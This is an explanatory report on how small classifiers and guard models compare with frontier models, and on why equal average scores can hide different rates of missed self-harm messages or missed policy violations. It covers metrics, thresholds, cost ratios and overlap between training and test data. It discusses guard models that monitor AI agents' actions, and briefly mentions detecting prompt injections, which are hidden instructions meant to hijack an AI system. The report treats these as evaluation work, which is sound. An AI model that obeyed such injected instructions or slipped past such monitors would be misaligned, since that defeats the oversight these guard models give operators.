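# Why equal average benchmark scores can hide safety-relevant failures

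## What is being compared when a small model is said to match a frontier model?

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe". AI companies use classifiers as safeguards around their larger products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a classifier, which it describes as a small AI model, on Claude.ai conversations to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional. A guard model is a classifier that checks another AI system's requests, answers or actions against a policy.

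The signs such a classifier looks for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Since January 1, 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) take this rule as a reason to measure how severe the risk is instead of just flagging it.

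An operator could give this screening to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time, or to a small model, meaning one with roughly ten billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) uses about the same cutoff and estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. Because the system reads every message, that saving gives the operator a strong reason to want the small model to be good enough. A claim to match the frontier means little without the name of the large model and the date, because the set of frontier models changes quickly. GPT-4o, for example, was a frontier model in 2024 but no longer is.

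### How a small model gets the job

Developers usually fine-tune a model for work like this by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning can have a large effect, even on models well above the small range. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model identified none of the high-risk calls in the test set before fine-tuning and 66.7% of them afterwards.

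In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Compression shrinks a finished model, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits (quantization) or deleting parameters that contribute little (pruning).

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used all three methods. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which labelled about 97,000 prompts in roughly eight hours. They then fine-tuned several students on those labels. The largest had 0.5 billion parameters, and after compression it took about an eighth of a second per request on an ordinary desktop processor. The researchers kept the teacher away from the test set, whose labels came from elsewhere. Had the teacher labelled the test as well,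 a student could have scored highly by copying the teacher's mistakes. Note also that the teacher is itself a small model by the ten-billion line, so a student that matches it has matched another small model.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose we run a self-harm classifier on 1,000 messages, 50 of which show real signs of danger. Each message is either dangerous or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts are invented for illustration.

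| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come out of this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all messages labelled correctly | (40 + 930) / 1,000 | 97.0% |
| Recall | Share of dangerous messages caught | 40 / 50 | 80.0% |
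| Miss rate | Share of dangerous messages let through | 10 / 50 | 20.0% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless messages flagged | 20 / 950 | 2.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are dangerous | 40 / 60 | 66.7% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.667 × 0.800 / (0.667 + 0.800) | 0.727 |

The 97% accuracy is much higher than the other scores because most of the test messages are harmless. A program that never flagged anything would still score 95%. F1 is harder to inflate this way because it leaves out the 930 harmless messages that the classifier correctly let through, and because the harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. For example, flagging all 1,000 messages would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. Their ordinary mean is 52.5%, but the F1 is only 9.5%.

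Recall and the false alarm rate each use a single row of the first table, so neither would change if the test had contained ten times as many harmless messages of the same kind. Precision uses both rows, so it depends heavily on how common dangerous messages are. On a million messages at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, the same classifier would catch 400 of the 500 dangerous messages and raise about 21,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. OpenAI similarly notes that when one person in 10,000 has a disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

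Published tests often have the opposite imbalance, with more harmful prompts than harmless ones. The test da Cruz Filho and colleagues used contains 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. On it, the 8-billion-parameter teacher has a precision of 99.3%, although it lets through 1,520 of the harmful prompts, about 26%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision on the 1,000 messages above would be about 44%.

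### The threshold

Many classifiers score each message, say between 0 and 1, and flag those above a threshold that a person chooses. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless ones. The threshold sets both the recall and the false alarm rate, and that pair is the classifier's operating point.

Suppose the operator of the classifier above decides that 20 false alarms are too many and raises the threshold, without retraining the model. The classifier now flags only 5 harmless messages, but it catches 30 dangerous ones instead of 40. Accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.5%, while the number of people in danger whom it misses doubles from 10 to 20.

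Da Cruz Filho and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for every model they tested, but a score of 0.5 need not mean the same thing in two different models. They had a good reason for not tuning the thresholds. The portion of their data meant for tuning contained no harmless prompts, so tuning would have pushed thresholds down with no penalty for false alarms. At 0.5, their 0.5-billion-parameter student caught 70.8% of harmful prompts with a false alarm rate of 3.8%, while a student of 66 million parameters caught 77.1% with a false alarm rate of 10.3%. We can't tell which is the better classifier from one threshold per model. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until both models had the same false alarm rate, and then compare recall.

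### Three layers of averaging

Accuracy is already an average over messages. Each message counts as 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and all messages have the same weight regardless of content.

Scores can be averaged over classes in two ways. A micro average pools all the cases before computing the score, so common classes dominate. A macro average computes a score for each class and then averages those scores, so a class with 50 messages counts as much as one with 950. Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that when the micro average includes every class and each case has one label, micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy.

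The choice can change which model wins. Give the two sets of counts from the threshold example to two separate models, A and B.

| | Dangerous caught (of 50) | Harmless let through (of 950) | Accuracy (micro) | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (80.0%) | 930 (97.9%) | 97.0% | 88.9% |
| Model B | 30 (60.0%) | 945 (99.5%) | 97.5% | 79.7% |

Model B scores half a point higher on accuracy but nine points lower on macro recall. One classifier at two different thresholds could produce these counts, so the ranking might not reflect any difference between the models.

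The choice of measure can change the ranking in real contests too. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners had an accuracy of 65.8% and a macro recall of 68.1%. A lower-ranked system had 66.4% and 66.9%, so it would have beaten that winner on accuracy. Its recall also varied less across the three classes, from 64.0% to 69.8%, compared with 51.4% to 87.8% for the winner. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that researchers use the same name for two formulas that can rank classifiers differently. One formula averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.

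A model's score also depends on how finely the labels divide the cases. Krishnan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. When they merged the levels into low and high risk, the service reached an F1 of 0.860 for high risk. Over all four levels, its macro F1 was 0.395, because it put too many posts in the most severe class. Even the 0.860 is only modestly better than the score of about 0.79 that a program would have got by marking every post as high risk, since 65% of the posts were high risk.

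The last layer is an average over several tasks or benchmarks (a benchmark is a standard set of test cases). Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) used all three layers in *MHDash*. They had models label 150 simulated conversations about mental health by type of concern and level of risk, computed a macro F1 for each of these two tasks, and averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, scored 0.24, and GPT-4o, with five examples in its prompt, scored 0.23.

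The two models appear to tie on that measure, and both do poorly. The small model was far more accurate at classifying risk level, at 68% against GPT-4o's 27%, but it found none of the conversations with severe risk, while GPT-4o found all of them. There were apparently only eight severe conversations, so the 100% is a shaky estimate of how GPT-4o would do on others. Still, a classifier that was any good at the task would be unlikely to miss all eight by chance. The same test can show a tie, a clear win for the small model or a clear win for GPT-4o, depending on which metric is reported.

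### Parity

An aggregate score is the average of results over many test cases or several benchmarks. Two models have parity when their aggregate scores on the same tests are equal or nearly equal. The claim that a small model matches a large one usually means only that they have parity in this sense.

*Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) compares a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task with a 70-billion-parameter model given a few examples in its prompt. Average accuracy over three kinds of harmful text was 86% for the small model and 83.5% for the large one. On the suicide and self-harm texts alone, the small model got 81% right and the large one 95%. Neither was a frontier model, and the comparison is partly between fine-tuning and prompting with examples.

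The difference behind the average can just as well favour the cheaper system. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, compared a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with a much simpler statistical classifier that works from words and word pairs. Overall accuracy was fairly close, at 88.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 91.9% for the simple classifier. But GPT-4o-mini missed 9.1% of the posts labelled as suicidal ideation, and the simple classifier missed 2.0%. (Those labels came mostly from the forum where a post appeared, not from a clinician, so some of the simple classifier's success may lie in recognising how people write on a particular forum.)

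A small model that matches a frontier model's average score is not necessarily worse in some hidden way. Two models that are each 97% accurate on the same 1,000 messages both make thirty errors, but not necessarily the same thirty. If a needless banner irritates a user for a moment and a missed message may lead to a death, two models with the same average can differ in how much harm their errors cause.

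## What do the claims of parity rest on?

One of the best cases for a small classifier comes from Airbnb, which uses one to screen user content for violations of its policy on pricing and payment transparency before publishing it. The classifier handles thousands of requests a minute and has to return a score within 200 milliseconds.

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, 2026) compares this classifier with commercial models. Gibson and Elmalaha built it by fine-tuning Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples of the task. On a weighted set of 10,000 held-out examples, fine-tuning raised the model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, about level with the best commercial models. Its median response time was 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. At Airbnb's volume, those two models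 cost roughly a hundred times as much as the single graphics processor that runs the small model. Below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, the two commercial models are cheaper, because a rented processor costs the same when it sits idle. Gibson and Elmalaha count both as frontier models, although Sonnet is not Anthropic's most capable line.

The small fine-tuned model matched its rivals on F1, but the scores were obtained differently. The fine-tuned model returns a score, so Gibson and Elmalaha tried a range of thresholds on the test examples and reported the best result. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only true or false, so each had a single operating point. With a prompt of about 400 words, GPT-6.1 Sol had 96% recall and 82% precision, for an F1 of 0.88. An F1 of 0.902 could mean 96% recall with 85% precision, or 85% recall with 96% precision. Airbnb would prefer high precision,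 since a false alarm blocks a legitimate post, but anyone screening for self-harm would want high recall. A longer prompt, with 2,700 words of rules and worked examples, raised the commercial generative models' F1 by one to three points, to roughly the level of the fine-tuned model.

### Guard models against frontier models

Some guard models take a written policy as input along with the text they check. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, has 20 billion parameters and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Its user can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares it with gpt-5-thinking, which was a frontier model when the tests were run in October 2025.

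| Test | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-oss-20b, before the safeguard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several policies at once, all labels correct | 43.6% | 43.2% | 32.1% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot), F1 | 79.9 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

On the test with several policies, both models scored low and differed by only 0.4 points. OpenAI counted a case as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. Under this strict rule, a model that judged each of eight policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 43%. So both models may be decent at applying a single policy, though each got something wrong in more than half of the cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so we can't tell whether the 0.4-point difference is more than noise. Each model scored higher on one of the other two tests,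 by 3.1 points and 1.1 points.

The model is smaller than its rival, but with 20 billion parameters it is also twice the size of the largest model this report counts as small. OpenAI does offer some support for truly small models, though. It has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its larger safety model examines.

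In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model of 4 billion parameters to check another model's answer sentence by sentence as it appears. On complete answers from five safety benchmarks, its average F1 was 88.7, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.5 and 78.7 for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Yu and colleagues call both rivals frontier models and tested them without giving them examples of the task. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than the guard model on one benchmark, BeaverTails, with 81.8 against 81.2.

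### Guard models against larger guard models

Many other claims of parity involve no frontier model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with only 0.3 billion parameters. Its average F1 over five benchmarks of harmful prompts was 87.7, which is 1.7 points below the best of its six rivals, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. On four benchmarks of harmful answers, it averaged 82.7, against 84.1 for the best rival. It responded to short inputs in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 milliseconds for a guard model with 8 billion parameters.

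All six rivals are guard models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The three that beat GLiGuard on prompts have only 7 or 8 billion, and the two with more than ten billion scored 82.5 and 69.6. GLiGuard's result is therefore good evidence that a guard model doesn't need billions of parameters to do well on these benchmarks, but it isn't evidence of how GPT-5.5 or any other frontier model would have scored. The scores behind the average also range from 69.0 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set to 99.0 on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful behaviour.

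Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports even better averages for a small guard model. Its 0.6-billion-parameter version, distilled from the 8-billion-parameter one, averages 82.5 on ten prompt benchmarks and 84.8 on seven answer benchmarks, compared with 82.8 and 85.7 for the larger version. The other models compared are again all guard models. The largest of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, averages 77.2 and 81.8.

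The small version's lead on prompts depends heavily on one benchmark. PolyGuard-7B, the best rival, averages 79.4, about three points less. On a benchmark of over-refusal, which checks whether a model flags harmless requests that look harmful, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 41.8 and PolyGuard-7B scores 10.3. Over the other nine benchmarks, both average 87.1. The advantage on harmless requests is useful, but a reader who sees only the averages might conclude that the smaller model is better at spotting harm in general.

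### Typed decision models

In September 2026 TypeSafe AI announced Jev, the first of what people now call typed decision models. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of named options, and the model returns a probability for each option in one pass, without generating any text. For example, an operator could send a message and the question "Does the writer show signs of wanting to harm themselves?" and get back 0.83 for yes and 0.17 for no.

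Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), an ordinary language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nimble, an open decision model with 9 billion parameters, labels the options A, B, C and so on, and reads off the probabilities of those letters. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary language models and finds that they work as decision models without further training. This makes decision models easy to build, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026) counts about 150 open ones on a single leaderboard. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Jev is a small model.

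*Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang et al., 2026) compares Jev with 19 general-purpose models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper classes six of the 19 as recent frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev averaged 86.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85.8%, which is a good example of parity, although none of the benchmarks is about safety.

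| Benchmark | Jev | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 91.8% | 70.2% |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| MathQA (mathematical word problems) | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.2% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 86.2% | 85.8% |

On MathQA, Jev scored lower than all 19 other models, including one with 7 billion parameters, and 17.7 points below the median of the frontier models. Li and colleagues suggest that the other models can work through a calculation in writing before they answer, while Jev has to choose at once. If they are right, Jev might also do poorly on safety decisions that take several steps, such as checking a payment against a policy with a limit, an exception and a deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored an oddly low 70.2% on WinoGrande, compared with 87.1% for the much older GPT-4o in the same table. Li and colleagues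 ran each frontier model once, and something in the set-up may have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran Jev on 37 datasets, six of them on safety, moderation or legal text. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of the 37 and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B on all of them, but neither rival is a frontier model. One of their results shows how much can depend on the threshold. They asked Jev to spot prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system that reads it. Jev ranked the texts very well: given one text with an injection and one without, it would score the injected one higher about 98% of the time. Yet at the default threshold of 0.5 it caught only half of the injections, with no false alarms. (There were only 116 texts, so both figures are rough.)

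*General Decision Models* (2026), a benchmark of 11,257 cases, finds that the strongest decision models are as accurate as language models that reason before they answer. Jev scored 78.4%, and an open model with 27 billion parameters scored 79.2%. The 4-billion-parameter version of that open model scored 71.9%, so parity holds for a medium-sized model but not yet for a small one.

### Simple baselines

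When a decision model matches a large language model on a task, a much simpler system might match it too. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) compared eleven ways of sorting 231 emails from one person's inbox into six types. The simplest trained system was a logistic regression, a statistical classifier that here weighs single words and pairs of words. It sorted 78.8% of the emails correctly. The best language model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, got 74.0% and Jev got 72.7%, but the regression's lead over these two was not statistically significant. The comparison did not include a frontier model.

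The word-count classifier never predicted the two rarest types, which together had only eight emails, and its macro F1 was 0.474, compared with 0.542 for Gemma. Lucca also worked out what an email assistant would do with each system's answers. With the word-count classifier, it would have ignored 18% of the emails that needed a reply or a task, compared with 4% for the best language model. Choosing a threshold that accounted for the harm of missing an email cut the 18% to 10%.

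Simple models can win by far more when the task has little to do with language. In *A First Glance at Jev for Network Traffic Classification*, Xu and Mei (2026) tried to identify which application had produced a stream of internet traffic, using only the size, direction and timing of the first ten data packets. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, got 70.0% right after training on 8,000 labelled records. Jev got 28.4% with 40 labelled examples in its prompt. On a subset of 100 records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37% and Jev 29%. This is hardly a fair comparison of methods, because the random forest had 200 times as many examples as Jev, but an operator who has 8,000 labelled records would be right to use them.

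Which model performs better often depends on the number of training labels. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measures how many labels DeBERTa-v3-large, an ordinary text classifier, needs to outperform Jev. It needed between 100 and 250 on hate speech, and between 2,500 and 5,000 on HWU64, a set of requests with 64 possible intents. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, it did not clearly outperform Jev even with the full training set.

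Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found that a decision model's advantage over word counts can also nearly disappear as training examples increase. They trained Laya, a decision model with about 0.4 billion parameters, and a word-count classifier on the same examples. With 143 examples, Laya was 21.1 points more accurate. With all 2,818, its lead was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. So a small model that ties with a large one on a benchmark may have learned the task well, or the benchmark may be so easy that a word-count classifier would also score well. Running a word-count classifier on the same benchmark takes very little compute and helps distinguish these two cases.

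### Why parity is plausible on narrow tasks

A classifier only has to choose one label from a short list, so it has no use for most of a frontier model's abilities, such as writing code, planning and holding a long conversation. Model size also seems to matter less on familiar material. Rastogi and Saravia trained decision models on 15 datasets and tested them on those datasets and five others. Increasing the base model from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy by 4 points on the familiar datasets and 11 points on the new ones. An operator with plenty of labelled data from its own traffic is closer to the familiar case, at least until the traffic changes.

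A model also learns things from labelled data that the name of a label leaves out. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 46 test sets from 23 published papers and replaced each paper's own method with Jev, giving it the label definitions but no examples. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had learned from labels for the task.

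Šuppa and Kopčan most often attributed Jev's shortfalls to a labelling convention that the label itself didn't state. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. A frontier model that sees only the label is likely to make the same mistake, however capable it is, but a small model trained on the annotators' labels can learn the convention from them.

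This explanation probably covers only part of the gap. When Šuppa and Kopčan added the conventions to Jev's questions, scores rose by 2.5 points on average, while fully optimised questions added 14.4. The explanation also implies a safety problem, because a model scores higher if it copies the annotators' mistakes along with their conventions. A frontier model could lose points for flagging a dangerous message that the annotators had wrongly marked as harmless.

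The comparison is usually between a small model that has trained on the task and a large one that hasn't. Šuppa and Kopčan also gave both kinds of model the same 500 training labels, plus some for validation, and measured how much of the gap between untrained Jev and each paper's own method a model could close. Fine-tuned encoders (small text classifiers such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa) closed 59% of the gap in the median case, and a fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B closed 97%. So the larger model was still better when both trained on the labels. The usual comparison is the one that matters for an operator who can't fine-tune a frontier model or can't afford to run one, but it doesn't show that the small model understands the task as well as the large one would with the same training.

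### What the tests shared with the training data

A small model has a further advantage if the test resembles its training data, and in most of these studies it does.

| Model | What its tests and training data had in common |
|---|---|
| Airbnb's classifier (2 billion effective parameters) | Both came from Airbnb's own task and applied the same policy. |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI trained the model, released the 2022 moderation set and supplied the policies for the tests. It doesn't describe the training labels. |
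| SentGuard (4 billion) | One of the five tests came from the dataset that its developers built to train it. |
| GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | One of the five prompt tests is the companion of its training set. The developers also used the test scores to choose the rule that combines its outputs, which added 0.7 points on prompts. |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6 billion) | The training data came from many public safety benchmarks, including S-Eval and BeaverTails, which also served as tests. |
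| Jev | Unknown, since TypeSafe hasn't published the training data. |
| Laya (0.4 billion) | The same language model wrote the training and test examples, with the same categories and answer options. Khan and Misri removed only exact duplicates. |

Airbnb wants to know how the classifier will do on Airbnb's content, so it should test on that content. Problems arise when someone treats the score as evidence about a different platform or policy.

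The overlap can also affect some comparisons more than others. Without the test from SentGuard's own dataset, its average falls from 88.7 to 86.2 and GPT-5.5's falls from 86.1 to 83.7, so its lead over the frontier model barely changes. But SentGuard loses its lead over other guard models, because Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B both score slightly higher on the four remaining tests.

Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, checked for overlap more carefully than most. He searched the training data of his decision models, which have between 17 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that 64 of the benchmark's 209 tasks shared a source or some text with it. Over all 209 tasks, his models with 68 and 150 million parameters beat a 435-million-parameter DeBERTa classifier by 4.9 and 5.9 points. On the 145 tasks where he found no overlap, he claims only that these models are at least on par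 with the classifier.

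## How can two classifiers share a score and differ in the errors that matter?

Two classifiers can get the same score while making different mistakes, even on a test that doesn't overlap with their training data. Suppose models A and B screen the same 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed (of 100) | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged (of 9,900) | 95 | 50 |
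| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm | 5,095 | 50,050 |

The two models also have the same precision, since half of each model's flags are correct (95 of 190 for A and 50 of 100 for B). Their F1 scores differ, at 0.66 for A and 0.50 for B.

To compare the damage, the operator has to decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, A's 5 misses and 95 false alarms are as bad as 5,095 false alarms, and B's 50 misses and 50 false alarms are as bad as 50,050, almost ten times as many.

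The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but the choice between A and B doesn't depend on its exact value. Model B has 45 more misses than A and 45 fewer false alarms, so A is better as long as a miss is worse than a false alarm. The same reasoning applies to any two models with equal accuracy on the same test, because they make the same total number of errors.

### Expected cost

The calculation generalises easily. Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of requests that are dangerous. Let m be the miss rate, f the false alarm rate, C the cost of a miss and c the cost of a false alarm. A request is dangerous with probability π, and the model then misses it with probability m. It is harmless with probability 1 − π, and the model then flags it with probability f. So on average:

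Cost per request = π × m × C + (1 − π) × f × c

For model A, this is 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.0096 × 1, or about 0.5095 per request, which gives the 5,095 over 10,000 requests.

An operator who picks a metric also picks a cost ratio, even without thinking about costs. If both costs are 1, the formula gives the share of requests that the model gets wrong, which is 1 minus its accuracy. Accuracy therefore gives a missed suicide threat the same weight as a needless banner. Macro recall weights the two classes equally, so one miss here counts as much as 99 false alarms. On that measure, A scores 97.0% and B scores 74.7%.

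When two models differ in accuracy, the ratio can decide which is better. Suppose one model has a lower miss rate and the other a lower false alarm rate. Their costs are equal when:

C / c = (1 − π) / π × (difference in false alarm rates) / (difference in miss rates)

Above this break-even ratio, the model with fewer misses is the better choice. The ratio depends on prevalence, which test designers often choose for convenience. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect defects in power lines, reports that defects make up 37.9% of its test cases but are ten to a hundred times rarer on real lines. A break-even ratio calculated from the test would therefore be about 15 to 160 times too low for real inspections.

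### AdaGuard-8B and GPT-5.2

Published results show the same trade-off. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of guard models that check the actions of AI agents. The guard reads a policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of what the agent did, writes a short analysis and lists the rules that the agent broke. The paper compares the 8-billion-parameter version with GPT-5.2, a frontier model when OpenAI released it in December 2025, on 500 cases that broke the policy and 500 that complied.

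| | AdaGuard-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 88.7 | 79.7 |
| Recall | 82.2% | 93.8% |
| Precision | 96.3% | 69.3% |
| Violations missed (of 500) | 89 | 31 |
| False alarms (of 500) | 16 | 208 |

The last two rows follow from the others. For example, a recall of 82.2% means that AdaGuard-8B caught 411 of the 500 violations, and a precision of 96.25% means that those 411 were among 427 flags, of which 16 were wrong. (A few of the errors are answers in an invalid format, which Feng and colleagues counted as wrong: eight for AdaGuard-8B and two for GPT-5.2.)

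The small model has clearly higher accuracy and F1, but it misses almost three times as many violations as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 has 58 fewer misses and 192 more false alarms, so on this test it is the better choice if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Most safety work easily meets that condition. But half of the test cases are violations. If only 1% of an operator's real cases were violations and the error rates stayed the same, the threshold would be 99 times as high, at about 330. An operator could then reasonably choose either model.

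The test also favours AdaGuard, because Feng and colleagues made the training and test sets with the same pipeline. They collected records of agents at work, then created variants by changing a rule in the policy or a fact in the record. They kept related variants in the same set and never trained AdaGuard on the test cases, but it had still seen almost 11,000 examples of the same kind in training, labelled in the same way. GPT-5.2 had no such training, so some of its 208 false alarms may come from reading the policies more strictly than the labellers did.

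Feng and colleagues also ran the models on DynaBench, a 543-case test from another research team. The counts below are again calculated from the published percentages.

| | F1 | Violations missed (of 267) | False alarms (of 276) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 80.7 | 50 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.3 | 67 | 25 |
| Jev | 81.2 | 75 | 14 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.1 | 67 | 59 |

Here AdaGuard-8B and GPT-5.2 miss the same number of violations, but AdaGuard raises more than twice as many false alarms. So AdaGuard's advantage on its own test doesn't carry over, although it still does much better than some older guard models. The top three rows, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-5.2 and Jev, match the invented example more closely. Their F1 scores are within 0.7 points of each other, but Jev misses one and a half times as many violations as Gemini and raises about a quarter as many false alarms. Each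 result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Are these just different thresholds?

AdaGuard may miss more violations than GPT-5.2 only because its reporting threshold is set high. With a lower threshold, it might catch as many and still raise fewer false alarms. The gap in missed violations would then come from the threshold, which an operator can change, rather than from a weaker ability to tell violations from compliant behaviour.

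This is a good reply, and the published figures can't refute it because they give only one operating point for each model. AdaGuard-8B has a recall of 82.2% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%, while GPT-5.2 has a recall of 93.8% and a false alarm rate of 41.6%. Neither model is better on both. If an operator also flagged a random 65% of the cases that AdaGuard lets through, recall would rise to GPT-5.2's level, but the false alarm rate would rise to 66%. Lowering AdaGuard's threshold should work better than random flagging, but it would have to work much better to keep the false alarm rate below 41.6% at that recall.

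The reply also doesn't help an operator who installs AdaGuard with its default settings. Someone has to find the better threshold first, and it may not hold for long, because an operating point depends on the cases as well as the model. GPT-5.2's false alarm rate was 41.6% on one test and 9.1% on the other, where its recall was also 19 points lower.

### Comparing at the same false alarm rate

To compare recall at the same false alarm rate, the operator picks a rate it can tolerate, say 1%, and sets each model's threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless cases. The model with the higher recall at those settings is better for this operator, and nobody has to agree on how bad a miss is.

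This requires a score with a range of values, but many guard models only answer "safe" or "unsafe". The usual solution, which *TWGuard* (2026) describes and Nimble uses, is to take the score from the probability of the first output token. That works for an open model, but the operator may not be able to get these probabilities from a commercial one.

To compare a large model with a small classifier, the operator can measure the large model's false alarm rate and set the classifier to match it. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for biosecurity hazards, did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and a classifier of genetic sequences. Under one way of scoring its answers, Claude flagged 1.5% of the harmless records and caught 28.1% of the hazardous ones. At the same false alarm rate, the classifier caught 92.1% of the hazardous records. According to the study, such comparisons are fragile because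 it had only 362 harmless records. A 1% false alarm rate on that set is about four records, so a few unusual ones could change the threshold a lot.

Researchers often avoid choosing an operating point by reporting the area under the ROC curve. This curve shows the recall at every false alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

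Most of the curve describes thresholds that nobody would use. A service that handles a million harmless messages a day would raise 10,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 300,000 at 30%. If the service can't go above 1%, only the leftmost hundredth of the graph matters, and that strip contributes at most 0.01 to the total area. One model could catch nearly all harmful messages in that strip while another caught almost none, and their total areas could still be equal if the second did slightly better elsewhere.

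*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a case close to this. Language models labeled text as safe or unsafe, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, a medium-sized model with 32 billion parameters, averaged over nine safety datasets.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
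| Area under the ROC curve | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Recall at 3% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Recall at 5% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Recall at 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

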